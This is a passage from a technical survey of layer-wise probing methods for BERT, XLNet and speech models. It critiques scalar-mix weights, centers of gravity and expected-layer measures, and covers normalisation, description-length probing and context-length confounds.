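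They probed multilingual BERT in English and German with the two scalar mixes described earlier, one for the verb and one for the word that fills the role. To interpret the mixing weights, they used KL divergence to compare them with the weights from simpler "anchor" tasks on the same model, such as identifying a word or labelling a dependency. KL divergence takes all the weights into account, while a center of gravity reduces them to one number.

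The weights for the word that fills the role resembled those for dependency labelling in all three schemes, while the weights for the verb depended on the scheme.

| Scheme | Role labels, English / German | English verb: closest to | German verb: closest to |
|---|---:|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 / 10 | Dependency labelling | Word identity |
| VerbNet | 23 / 29 | Word identity, with some use of deeper syntactic layers | Word identity |
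| FrameNet | 189 / 300 | Word identity | Word identity |

VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to the group a verb belongs to, so predicting those roles requires identifying the verb, which is easiest from the lower layers. English PropBank assigns its numbered roles in much the same way for every verb. The German PropBank labels have the same names, but annotators first labelled the corpus in the FrameNet style, and a later project converted the labels semi-automatically. The numbering therefore stays consistent within each FrameNet situation, which probably explains why the German PropBank probe behaved like the FrameNet one.

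In this case, an apparent difference between English and German in how the model processes semantic roles would have come from differences between two annotation projects. The choice of annotation scheme can also affect comparisons between tasks. Tenney and colleagues used PropBank-style roles, the scheme closest to syntax, so their finding that semantic roles come shortly after dependencies may not hold for other definitions of a semantic role.

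Kuznetsov and Gurevych also returned to proto-roles, where Tenney and colleagues had found almost uniform weights. They trained a separate probe for each of 11 attributes, such as whether a participant acts on purpose or changes location. For the verb, there was again no clear preference for particular layers. For the participant, several attributes had profiles like those for dependencies and ordinary semantic roles, and most of these attributes were typical of a grammatical subject. A probe that predicts all the attributes from one shared mix may average out such preferences. The experiments also used different models and probes, so this averaging can explain only part of the earlier result.

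The German role probes were 59% to 73% accurate, much lower than the 92% to 96% of the English ones. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute the gap to the smaller German training set. The German probes' mixing weights still formed patterns that made linguistic sense. A center of gravity can be computed for any trained probe, even an inaccurate one, so it should be read alongside the probe's score.

### How the order develops during training

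All of these studies examined finished models. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) followed the center of gravity through training. They used 29 saved versions of a BERT model from between 20,000 and 2 million training steps, and trained models themselves to get 29 more from the first 20,000 steps. Each version had five random starting points, which made 290 models in total. They trained linear probes with a scalar mix on each one for nine tasks, from parts of speech to sentiment and sentence inference.

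The centers of gravity moved in stages:

1. Before any training, the probes already had centers of gravity and, on some tasks, fairly good scores. F1 on parts of speech and coreference was above 60%, probably because the probes memorised the random but fixed vectors of individual words.
2. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, the centers for all nine tasks dropped into the lower half of the model.
3. Up to about 10,000 steps they climbed, while scores rose steeply.
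4. Until about 500,000 steps the tasks separated. Syntactic tasks settled toward the middle layers, topic classification moved lower, and sentiment and inference moved higher.

The pipeline order therefore emerges late in training. Part-of-speech tagging reached 90% of its final F1 within 10,000 steps, the first 0.5% of training, but the tasks continued to share layers long afterwards. Probing the model at 10,000 steps would have produced good scores but shown little of the order that Tenney and colleagues describe.

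The random starting point had little effect on the centers of gravity but a large effect on the directions that the probes used. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angle between the subspaces that two probes use, where 0° means the same subspace and 90° means nothing in common. Probes for the same task were always more than 80° apart between models with different starting points. The models thus encoded a property at similar depths but along almost unrelated directions, which makes depth the more repeatable description of a model, at least for models with the same architecture and training data.

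The study's probes were linear, and on question answering, one of the more difficult tasks, most of their scores were close to the 50% random baseline, so the center of gravity for that task describes a probe that had learned little. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and advise testing specific tasks with interventions during training.

### The expected layer of a single structure

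The expected layer can also describe parts of a task. *Derivational Probing* (2025) uses it to examine whether BERT builds the grammatical structure of a sentence from small phrases upward or from the main verb downward. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the link between "positive" and "reviews" is part of what the paper calls micro-syntactic structure, the structure within small phrases. The macro-syntactic structure consists of the links from "received" to the words that depend directly on it, such as "film" and "reviews".

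The method replaces the classifier with a structural probe, which learns a matrix $B_\ell$ so that distances between words match their distances in the grammatical tree. If $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the scalar mix of layers 0 to $\ell$ for word $i$, the probe computes

$$d_\ell(i,j) = \lVert B_\ell\, m_i^{(\ell)} - B_\ell\, m_j^{(\ell)} \rVert_2,$$

and training brings this close to the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. An algorithm then joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The score $S(\ell)$ for a structure is the share of its links that appear in that tree, and the expected layer follows from the usual formula.

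This design avoids one weakness in comparisons between tasks. Tenney and colleagues trained different probes on different labels, so differences in expected layer could come partly from the labels or the training sets. Here, one probe at each layer predicts the whole tree, and only the choice of links to score differs.

The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser, and five random seeds. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-syntactic structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types. The paper concludes that BERT works from the bottom up, completing phrases first and then attaching them to the verb. This order does not hold for all transformers. In GPT-2, which reads a sentence from left to right, the expected layers for small and large structures were close together, as if both developed in parallel.

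The cumulative probes' scores levelled off in the middle layers and did not fall afterwards, whereas single-layer structural probes usually get worse near the top. *Derivational Probing* attributes this to the scalar mix, which still gives the probe access to the lower layers. The flat curve shows that the upper layers add little to what the probe already had, but not whether they still contain the structure.

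The paper also tries to connect the expected layer to the model's mistakes. BERT had to prefer "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to the same sentence with "avoids". The macro-syntactic structure tended to have a lower expected layer when BERT-base failed than when it succeeded, and a higher one when BERT-large failed. The paper infers that there is an optimal range of layers for assembling the sentence, and that doing so too early or too late causes errors.

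That inference rests on very few errors. BERT-base was right on 984 of 1,000 examples and BERT-large on 983, so the averages for failures come from 16 and 17 sentences. The error bars show variation between random seeds of the probe and don't measure whether another 16 failures would look the same. The opposite directions in the two models are consistent with an optimal range, but also with chance.

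### Newer language models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and models of its generation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), titled *Echoes of BERT* in a 2025 version, extended layer-by-layer probing to 25 models, from BERT-base to Qwen2.5-7B. The published version covers six languages and probes for lexical identity (which word a token belongs to, regardless of its form) and inflection (features such as number and tense).

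They describe depth by what a probe can decode at each layer. Inflection was linearly decodable throughout, while lexical identity was prominent early and weakened with depth. Cumulative scoring would miss this weakening because a cumulative probe always has access to layer 0. Its score would start high and stay high, and the expected layer would summarise only the small improvements, if any, from later layers. For inflection, too, an average layer would suggest a particular location, although the layer-by-layer results show none.

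Li and Subramani also tracked models during pretraining and found that inflection stabilised early while lexical identity kept changing. Syntax similarly stabilised early in *Subspace Chronicles*. Neither inflection nor lexical identity is among the eight tasks in the BERT study, so these results don't settle whether newer models follow the full pipeline order.

*Where meaning lives* (2026) covers a wider range of meanings, probing ten models for 58 psycholinguistic features, which are properties of words that psychologists measure. The layers where a feature seemed to be located depended strongly on how the researchers obtained the word's vector, and the layer-wise profiles differed between words in context and words in isolation. Across models and methods, though, the dimensions of meaning appeared in a shared order from shallower to deeper layers, and this order was more stable than the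 layer numbers, as in BERT.

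## Whether a mixing weight measures a layer's information

A center of gravity is only as informative as the mixing weights behind it. Tenney and colleagues assumed that a layer with a larger weight holds more information about the task, and many later studies read the weights the same way. That reading depends on four claims:

- The weight shows how much the layer contributes to the mixed vector.
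- The contribution is the layer's own, and not something that other layers contain as well.
- Training the probe again would produce roughly the same weights.
- A layer with a large weight is also a layer from which a single-layer probe can read the property well.

Any of these can be false even when the probe predicts well, because training adjusts the weights only to improve the predictions.

### Differences in scale

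A layer contributes $s_\ell h_\ell$ to the mix, so its contribution depends on the norm (length) of its hidden states as well as on its weight. Suppose two layers contribute equally, but the vectors in layer 1 are ten times as long as those in layer 2. Then $10 s_1 = s_2$, and since the weights sum to 1, they are about 0.09 and 0.91. Someone who compared only the weights would conclude that layer 2 matters ten times as much as layer 1.

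More generally, multiplying every hidden state in layer $\ell$ by a positive constant $c_\ell$ changes nothing about the information in the model. The probe can make exactly the same predictions as before with

$$s'_\ell = \frac{s_\ell / c_\ell}{\sum_k s_k / c_k}, \qquad \gamma' = \gamma \sum_k \frac{s_k}{c_k}.$$

In the four-layer example, the mixing weights were 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, with a center of gravity of 2.70. If the values in layer 0 were ten times smaller, keeping the same predictions would require a weight of 0.34 on that layer, and the center of gravity would drop to 1.86. A strong penalty on the $a_\ell$ keeps the weights nearly equal, so the mix could not compensate for the smaller values, and layer 0 would contribute too little.

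The best-known dispute about scale concerns XLNet, a 2019 language model that learns by predicting tokens in shuffled order. Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues compared six ways of condensing a span into one vector in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (2020), applying each to a scalar mix of frozen layers. On coreference, the two methods that worked best with XLNet-large put the most weight on layer 0, where the vectors contain no context. Toshniwal and colleagues called this odd but did not explain it.

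Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, interpreted the result as a claim that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings, and rejected that claim. They measured the length of the hidden-state vectors for 500 sampled tokens. XLNet's vectors were far shorter in layer 0 than in any other layer, while BERT's were about the same length in every layer. They concluded that the large weight on layer 0 compensates for its short vectors. This explanation is plausible but untested on the model in question, because they measured the 12-block XLNet and the disputed weights come from the 24-block one.

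Speech models provide more direct evidence. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained scalar mixes on frozen speech models. In the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer had very small values and an extremely large mixing weight. Yet when they tested the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 alone, it held little useful information. They infer that the weights both even out the layers' scales and pick out the informative layers.

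As a remedy, Fayyaz and colleagues propose normalising the hidden states before mixing them. Yang and colleagues did this with layer normalisation and found that it didn't affect the probes' performance, so the only drawback is a small amount of extra computation.

Rescaling the mixing weights may not fully correct them. Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, use the weights to identify each block's contribution to a task. In one of their architectures the blocks have different widths, so a learned matrix $A_\ell$ first maps each block's output to a common width. Doubling $A_\ell$ and halving $s_\ell$ would leave the contribution unchanged, so they multiply each weight by the size of its matrix. This corrects for the matrix but not for the length of the block's output. For WavLM Large, one of the models with tiny values in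 its last layer, they describe no correction.

Even when vectors have equal length, the part that varies with the label can differ in scale between layers. Suppose every hidden state has length 1, but that part has length 0.5 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 2, while the rest is the same for every token. Equal contributions to the prediction again require weights of 0.09 and 0.91. Z-scoring gives each dimension of a layer a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, which removes the constant part.

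Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, tested how z-scoring affects a linear part-of-speech probe on 13 concatenated layers, or 9,984 numbers per word. They selected the numbers that mattered most to the probe and counted how many came from each layer. With XLNet's raw hidden states, none came from layer 0, but after z-scoring, layer 0 supplied more than any other layer. In BERT, z-scoring moved the last layer from the smallest contribution to one of the largest.

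Small values therefore had the opposite effect here from their effect in a scalar mix. A concatenated probe needs large weights to use small values, and this experiment penalized large weights, which probably explains why the probe ignored layer 0. A scalar mix can scale up all of a layer's values with a single number, which usually isn't penalized.

### Description-length probing

Fayyaz and colleagues also compared layers without mixing weights, using a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020). The method probes each layer separately and measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states.

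If both sides have a trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. But the receiver doesn't have the probe at the start, so the total must include the cost of obtaining it. Voita and Titov count this cost in two ways. The variational code adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, with fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The online code never sends the probe. It works as follows:

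1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block of labels, up to 0.2% of the data.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats with blocks that roughly double in size until all the labels have arrived.

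If the blocks end at examples $t_1, \dots, t_S$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

$$t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j).$$

The total is small if a probe can learn the property from few examples. The table shows the results for part-of-speech tags and ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. Without any prediction, the tags would take about 5,100 kilobits.

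| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |

Layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same accuracy, and which scored higher depended on the random seed. The code for layer 2 was about a fifth longer with either method, and this difference held across five seeds. Code length also helps detect memorisation. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random word labels (96.3%) than on real tags, but encoding the random labels took 267 kilobits with the variational code.

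Fayyaz and colleagues applied the online code to the 12-block versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, a model that learns to spot replaced words. They report compression, the length without any prediction divided by the length of the code, so higher is better. For dependency labelling, XLNet's compression was lowest at layer 0 (5.0) and highest at layer 6 (14.1), while BERT's was highest at layer 8 (15.3). Over five tasks, XLNet's linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers than BERT's, and ELECTRA's in later ones. These results partly support the idea that XLNet encodes linguistic properties early, but its best layers are near the middle rather than at the embeddings.

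They then took an average layer number, weighted by compression. For dependency labelling, this average is 6.5 for BERT and 6.1 for XLNet, although the peaks are two layers apart. Every layer compresses the labels to some extent, which pulls the average toward the midpoint of 6, so the layer-by-layer curves are more useful.

Description length doesn't make layers compete for weight, but it can still depend on the scale of their vectors. Short vectors may slow a probe's training, which would lengthen the online code, and Fayyaz and colleagues describe no normalisation for these probes. Sajjad and colleagues found that z-scoring raised XLNet's scores on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, from 69.6 to 80.7 for layer 0 and from 66.6 to 82.2 for the last layer. Scale may therefore explain some of the low compression in XLNet's lowest and highest layers.

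Layer 0 can also be useful to a coreference probe. Voita and Titov's coreference probe was 89.9% accurate on ELMo's layer 0 and 92.9% on its best layer, so most pairs in that dataset can be decided from the words alone. Part of XLNet-large's weight on layer 0 could therefore reflect information that the probe needed.

### Shared content in the residual stream

Suppose a researcher has dealt with scale. A weight still doesn't belong to one layer's computation, because each hidden state includes most of the one before it. Let $u_k$ be everything that block $k$ adds to the residual stream, so that $h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_\ell$. Substituting this into the mix, and using the fact that the weights sum to 1, gives

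$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} t_k\, u_k, \qquad t_k = \sum_{\ell=k}^{L} s_\ell.$$

The coefficient $t_k$ of block $k$'s output is the sum of the mixing weights for layer $k$ and every layer above it, since all of those layers contain that output. In the four-layer example, the coefficients follow a very different pattern across layers than the mixing weights do.

| Layer or block | Mixing weight of the layer | Coefficient of the block's output |
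|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Layer 3 has four times the weight of layer 1, but block 1's output has a larger coefficient in the mix than block 3's. A layer's weight is its block's coefficient minus the next block's, $s_\ell = t_\ell - t_{\ell+1}$, so layer 3's weight of 0.40 is the drop from 0.65 to 0.25 between blocks 3 and 4. This drop may be large because block 3 adds something useful, or because block 4 adds something that interferes with the prediction.

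The blocks' coefficients can never increase with depth, because no mixing weight is negative. If only block 4's output carried the property, the mix could not isolate that output. Putting all the weight on layer 4 would give all four blocks a coefficient of 1, and the mix would do the same if every block carried part of the property.

The coefficients in the table add up to 2.70, the center of gravity. The sum equals the center of gravity for any mix, because layer $\ell$'s weight appears in exactly $\ell$ of the coefficients. The center of gravity therefore measures how much of the blocks' output the mix includes in total, not which block produced the property.

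Blocks can also remove information. If block 1 adds a feature and block 3 cancels it by adding its negative, the feature's coefficient in the mix is $t_1 - t_3 = 0.30$, the combined weight of layers 1 and 2, which are the two layers that contain the feature.

These results are exact only if the running sum is not normalised between blocks. Many newer transformers normalise only the copy of the residual stream that each block reads, so the running sum stays a plain sum. BERT normalises the sum itself. If this scaled the sum to 80% of its size once per block, the four coefficients would be 0.52, 0.54, 0.48 and 0.20. Earlier outputs would then shrink with depth, though they would still contribute to the mix through every later layer. In a real model, the scaling factor varies from token to token.

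Normalising the hidden states before mixing does not solve this problem. If $n_\ell$ is the length of $h_\ell$, dividing each hidden state by its length gives block $k$'s output a coefficient of

$$\sum_{\ell=k}^{L} \frac{s_\ell}{n_\ell},$$

which still collects weight from all the layers above.

### Weights that the data do not determine

When layers overlap, different weights can produce the same mix. Suppose layers $a$ and $b$ are identical, with $h_a = h_b$. Then

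$$s_a h_a + s_b h_b = (s_a + s_b)\, h_a,$$

and only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. If the sum is 0.6, the probe does equally well with 0.6 and 0, with 0.3 and 0.3, or with 0 and 0.6. No amount of data could favour one split over another. If training starts from equal weights, the two layers receive the same gradient and stay equal. If it starts from unequal weights, they remain unequal. A term that rewards concentrated weights, such as the one Barreiros and colleagues used, would push the split toward a single layer. In each case the split reflects the training set-up.

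Layers are rarely identical, but a weaker condition has a similar effect. If blocks 11 and 12 add the same vector, then layer 11 lies exactly halfway between layers 10 and 12. Weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 on these three layers then give the same mix as 0.3, 0 and 0.3, even though layer 11 has the largest weight in the first set and none in the second. The center of gravity is the same for both sets, so an average over layers can be more stable than the individual weights.

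In real models the layers are similar enough for this to matter. Ashihara and colleagues found that adjacent layers of WavLM Base had the most similar hidden states. Similar layers receive similar gradients, which may be why de Vries and colleagues found that mixing weights changed smoothly with depth.

Toshniwal and colleagues tested how much the exact weights matter by retraining their coreference probes with a plain average in place of the learned weights. On XLNet-large, this lowered the score by only 0.1 points on average over the six span methods. For the two methods whose weights had peaked at layer 0, the score fell by 0.2 points in one case and not at all in the other. If a probe does about as well without a peak, the peak is weak evidence about where the model stores the information. The learned weights mattered more on SpanBERT-large, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole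 spans, where the plain average lowered the score by about a point.

### Agreement with single-layer scores

A direct check is to train a separate probe on each layer and see whether the layers with large mixing weights also score well alone. Speech researchers have done this most thoroughly, because SUPERB, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues maintain, produces mixing weights as a by-product. SUPERB tests frozen speech models on 15 tasks, from transcription to recognising emotions. For each task, it trains a small model on a scalar mix of the speech model's layers, without the overall scale $\gamma$, and researchers can plot the learned weights.

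Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, compared mixing weights with single-layer scores for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the layers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The mean correlation over ten combinations of task and model was 0.66, so the weights partly indicated which layers scored well on their own.

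A simpler measure matched the single-layer scores more closely. Canonical correlation analysis finds the linear projections of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly with each other. Pasad and colleagues applied it to each layer's hidden states and the identities of the spoken words. The resulting word-similarity score had a mean correlation of 0.90 with the single-layer scores, even though it was the same for every task and did not use task labels.

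Their tasks included transcribing speech and classifying what the speaker wanted. A word measure is well suited to these, but there is no reason to expect it to find the best layer for recognising a voice. Pasad and colleagues also mention no normalisation, so differences in scale may account for some of the weights' poorer showing. Single-layer scores are an imperfect standard too. Training on speech recognition failed for layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 model, even though their hidden states were fairly similar to the speech sounds.

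Yang and colleagues removed the difference in scale by normalising every layer. They compared weights with single-layer scores on five tasks, testing only the odd-numbered layers to save computation. The table gives the rank correlations, with scores arranged so that higher is better.

| Task | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phoneme recognition | 0.393 | 0.031 |
| Speaker identification | 0.494 | 0.007 |
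| Emotion recognition | 0.371 | 0.041 |
| Voice conversion | −0.693 | 0 (rounded) |
| Speech enhancement | 0.711 | 0 (rounded) |

They conclude that the weights reflect layer performance only for speech enhancement, the task of removing noise from a recording. This conclusion is a little too strong, since three of the other four correlations are positive with p-values below 0.05. But neighbouring layers are not independent observations, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 are also too weak to identify the best layer. On speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best layer in either wav2vec 2.0 Large or HuBERT Large. Unlike the weights, single-layer scores changed smoothly with depth.

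In voice conversion, which makes a recording sound as if a particular person had spoken it, the mix favoured layers that did badly alone. Yang and colleagues explain that the task works best with hidden states that don't reveal the original speaker, because the test uses speakers the system did not hear in training. A mix that includes layers with a lot of speaker information leaks the original voice. The weights depend on the training data, where this information does no harm, while the single-layer scores come from the test.

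Mixing weights and single-layer scores can disagree even with unlimited data and no differences between training and test. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, layers 1 and 2 both hold $y + e$, and layer 3 holds $y + f$, where $e$ and $f$ are independent, normally distributed noise with variances of 1 and 1.5. Single-layer probes are right 84% of the time on layers 1 and 2, and 79% on layer 3. The best mix weights each source of noise by the inverse of its variance, which gives 0.6 to $e$ and 0.4 to $f$. If layers 1 and 2 share their 0.6 equally, the mixing weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and accuracy is 90%. Layer 3 has the largest weight, although it is the least accurate alone, because its evidence is independent while layers 1 and 2 split the weight for the same evidence.

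Researchers have continued to treat the weights as evidence of what each layer encodes. Peng, Ashihara and colleagues (2025), in *TS-SUPERB*, extended the benchmark to tasks that involve following one speaker among several. For WavLM Base+, the weights for transcription peaked at layer 10, both with one speaker and with several. Peng and colleagues took this as a sign that the top layers encode semantic information, but they report no single-layer scores to support this and mention no normalisation. The peak could mean that the layers there are useful, but it could also reflect short vectors at that depth.

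In *VARAN*, Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) cite the finding that weights do not track layer performance. They also object to fixed weights because different recordings may need different layers. Their method puts a separate classifier on each layer and computes new weights for every input. During training, a penalty keeps those weights close to a preset curve, which they choose by its results on validation data. They interpret the chosen curves as evidence of where the useful features are, and conclude that speech recognition benefits most from the last layer. However, they tried only two curves for that task, and both peak at or near the last layer. They also did not freeze the speech models, so training could move information between layers.

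### Stability across runs and sentences

If the data only partly determine the weights, repeated training should produce different weights. Xiao and Vu (2026) observed this in *Layer-Wise Decision Fusion for Fake Audio Detection Using XLS-R*. They trained a softmax mix of the 25 layers of a frozen speech model to detect synthetic speech, repeating the training five times and changing only the random seed. Each run gave high weights to a few layers, but those layers differed between runs.

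Performance varied much less than the weights did. The equal error rate, at which the rate of missed fakes equals the rate of false alarms, averaged 7.0% on test data from the same collection, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Xiao and Vu attribute the shifting weights to "feature collapse", in which a few layers receive nearly all the weight. Redundancy between the layers would produce the same pattern.

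Their alternative gives each layer its own classifier and learns weights for the classifiers' scores. These weights were more consistent, with high values on layers 4 to 8 and 18 to 21 in every run, and the error rate fell to 4.9%. Each classifier measures how similar a recording is to a learned reference for real speech, so the scores are on a common scale, which may have helped. Weights on scores are also easier to interpret than weights on vectors, because each score is already a prediction.

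Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, studied a more flexible probe they call GridLoc. For each layer of the 12-block BERT, a small recurrent network assigns attention weights to the tokens and condenses the sentence into one vector. A second set of attention weights then combines the layer vectors for a classifier. The layer weights depend on the sentence, unlike those of an ordinary scalar mix. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on ten sentence-level tasks with 20 random seeds, and recorded the weights in each of 30 passes through the training data.

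The weights varied in three ways:

- **Between sentences.** For each task, they found the layer with the highest weight in every test sentence and measured the spread. The standard deviation was at least one full layer in six of the ten tasks, according to their table, though their text puts it at eight. It ranged from 0.58 layers for the depth of the grammatical tree to 2.36 for the tense of the main verb.
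- **Between seeds.** One task is to detect whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words. With one seed, the preferred layer had a standard deviation of 2.16 and many sentences favoured layer 12. With another seed, the standard deviation was 0.78 and the cluster at layer 12 was gone.
- **During training.** In one run on a task about out-of-place words, the average weights did not settle until about the fifteenth pass.

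The weights on tokens were much steadier. In nine of the ten tasks, the probe usually attended to the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. To identify tense, for instance, it put most weight on the verb or its ending. The information needed for a task may therefore have a clear location in the sentence but no clear location among the layers.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether the layer weights separate simple properties from complex ones. Over all seeds and passes, the preferred layer had a rank correlation of 0.50 with a three-step order of surface, syntactic and semantic tasks. The preferred layers were lower for surface tasks, such as estimating sentence length. Among the syntactic and semantic tasks, the correlation was only 0.13. Including every pass probably weakened the correlations, since the weights had not yet settled in the early passes.

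Despite this variation, Niu and colleagues argue that attention weights are a better guide to a model than probe scores are. They say the weights do not overfit, because training optimises the predictions and not the weights. They also cite earlier research as evidence that attention is generally a good indicator of which features matter. Finally, they point out that a researcher can choose exactly what the attention ranges over.

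The argument about overfitting is weak. Training adjusts the attention weights to reduce the same loss as the rest of the probe, so they can also fit chance patterns in the training data. Their point about control is sound, and that control allowed them to discover the stable token positions. Pasad and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the literature on attention. They were not surprised that layer weights were unreliable, because other researchers had reported similar problems with attention weights in language models.

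GridLoc's results don't transfer directly to a fixed scalar mix, because GridLoc has many more parameters and its recurrent network can learn to condense the sentence differently in each run. Variation between sentences may also be real, since an ambiguous sentence might need deeper layers than a simple one, and a fixed mix averages over such differences. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that centers of gravity changed little between random starting points in their study of BERT's training, and Toshniwal and colleagues found fairly consistent weights across their six span methods. Evidently, the broad profile of the weights can be repeatable even when individual weights are not.

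### Using normalised and repeated weights

Mixing weights are most useful for comparing tasks on the same model. If a layer's scale multiplies its weight by some factor, that factor is the same for every task, so it cancels when a researcher divides the layer's weight for one task by its weight for another. For example, if a layer gets five times as much weight for coreference as for part-of-speech tagging, relative to the other layers, short vectors don't explain the difference. The factor may not cancel in comparisons between models, because their norms can differ, as they do between BERT and XLNet.

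To use the weights this way, a researcher would normalise the layers, train the mix with several seeds and report the spread. Training probes on a plain average of the layers as well would show whether the learned weights affect the score. If the same group of neighbouring layers gets most of the weight in every run, and the plain average does clearly worse, those layers are good candidates for single-layer probes. For a model with 81 hidden states, five runs of the mix and ten single-layer probes would take 15 training runs, instead of 81 to probe every layer. The search could still miss the best layer, as it would have for speaker identification.

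A low weight is harder to interpret. It shows that the probe could do without that layer when it had access to the others. This could be because the layer lacks the information or because a neighbouring layer contains the same information.

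## Whether the expected layer locates a task

Unlike the mixing weights, the expected layer comes from probe scores on evaluation data, so differences in scale between layers barely affect it. But averaging the differential scores can mislead, and the scores depend on the test examples and the probe as well as the model.

### Flat, negative and duplicated scores

Suppose every block of a 24-block model adds the same amount to the cumulative score. The expected layer is then

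$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 24}{24} = 12.5,$$

which looks like the middle of the model. A task that gains half of its score at layer 12 and half at layer 13 also gets 12.5, although only this second task has a location. The KL divergence from equal shares separates the two, at 0 bits for the flat profile and 3.6 bits for the concentrated one, so a researcher should report it alongside the expected layer.

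The average can also fall outside the model. If a four-block model has differential scores of 10, 0, 0 and −8, the expected layer is

$$\frac{1\cdot 10 + 4\cdot(-8)}{10 - 8} = -11.$$

A weighted average can fall outside the range of the layers if any weight is negative. Tenney and colleagues saw scores drop mainly in the last one or two layers, where a drop moves the average most because the layer number is largest.

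Even a small drop in score can noticeably shift the expected layer when the total gain is small. Suppose a 12-block model's score rises from 97.9% to 99.1% at layer 6, a range like the one de Vries and colleagues found for named entities, and then stays level. The expected layer is 6. If the score instead drops by 0.2 points at layer 12, the expected layer falls to 4.8. With a total rise of 10 points, the same drop would lower it only to 5.9.

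Setting negative differential scores to zero keeps the expected layer within the model's range of layers but biases it. Suppose a task gains 5 points at layer 1 of a 24-block model and nothing afterwards, and each probe's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Without zeroing, the expected layer centers on 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 layers. With zeroing, only the upward errors at layers 2 to 24 count, which moves the expected layer to about 6.

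Cumulative scoring also gives all the credit for shared information to the lowest layer that has it. If layers 5 and 20 encode the label equally well, the probe can read it at layer 5, so layer 20 gets a differential score of zero. A researcher who added layers from the top down would credit layer 20 instead. The expected layer can therefore indicate how many blocks the model runs before the probe can first read a property. It can't show which layers hold the property, and it would miss a later block that recomputed it.

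### Short and long contexts

The expected layer also depends on which examples are in the test set. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) studied the effect of context length, the amount of text the model must process to make a prediction. They measured it as the distance from the start of the first marked span to the end of the last. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", linking "Disney" to "it" has a context length of 3.

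They used the 12-block BERT and all eight edge-probing tasks except part-of-speech tagging. They trained the probes on all context lengths, then grouped the test examples by context length in ranges of three, such as 0–2 and 3–5, with the longest examples in a separate group. Narrower ranges would have left some groups with less than 1% of the examples. The expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations as they added longer examples to the test set.

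A difference in context lengths can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose the probe resolves task B one layer earlier than task A at both short and long lengths, but most of A's examples are short and most of B's are long.

| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of short examples | Expected layer, all examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 9 | 90% | 3.6 |
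| B | 2 | 8 | 20% | 6.8 |

Over the whole test set, B seems to come 3.2 layers later than A. The last column assumes that short and long examples gain equally from context. If the score is accuracy, the general formula is

$$E = \frac{\sum_c p_c\, G_c\, E_c}{\sum_c p_c\, G_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of examples with context length $c$, $G_c$ is their total gain from context and $E_c$ is their expected layer. A group that gains a lot from context therefore counts for more than its share of the examples.

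Slobodkin and colleagues found such a reversal with dependencies and named entities. Dependencies had the lower expected layer in every range of context lengths, but they would have the higher one if all the dependency examples had a length of 9 or more and all the entity examples had a length of 3 to 5. The order of semantic roles and constituents can also reverse. Semantic roles came later in every range, but they would seem to come earlier if their examples were all very short and the constituent examples were all long.

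To compare two tasks fairly, Slobodkin and colleagues give both the same distribution of context lengths. They use a quantity from causal analysis called the natural direct effect,

$$\mathrm{NDE}_{A \to B} = \sum_c \big(E_{B,c} - E_{A,c}\big)\, P(c \mid A),$$

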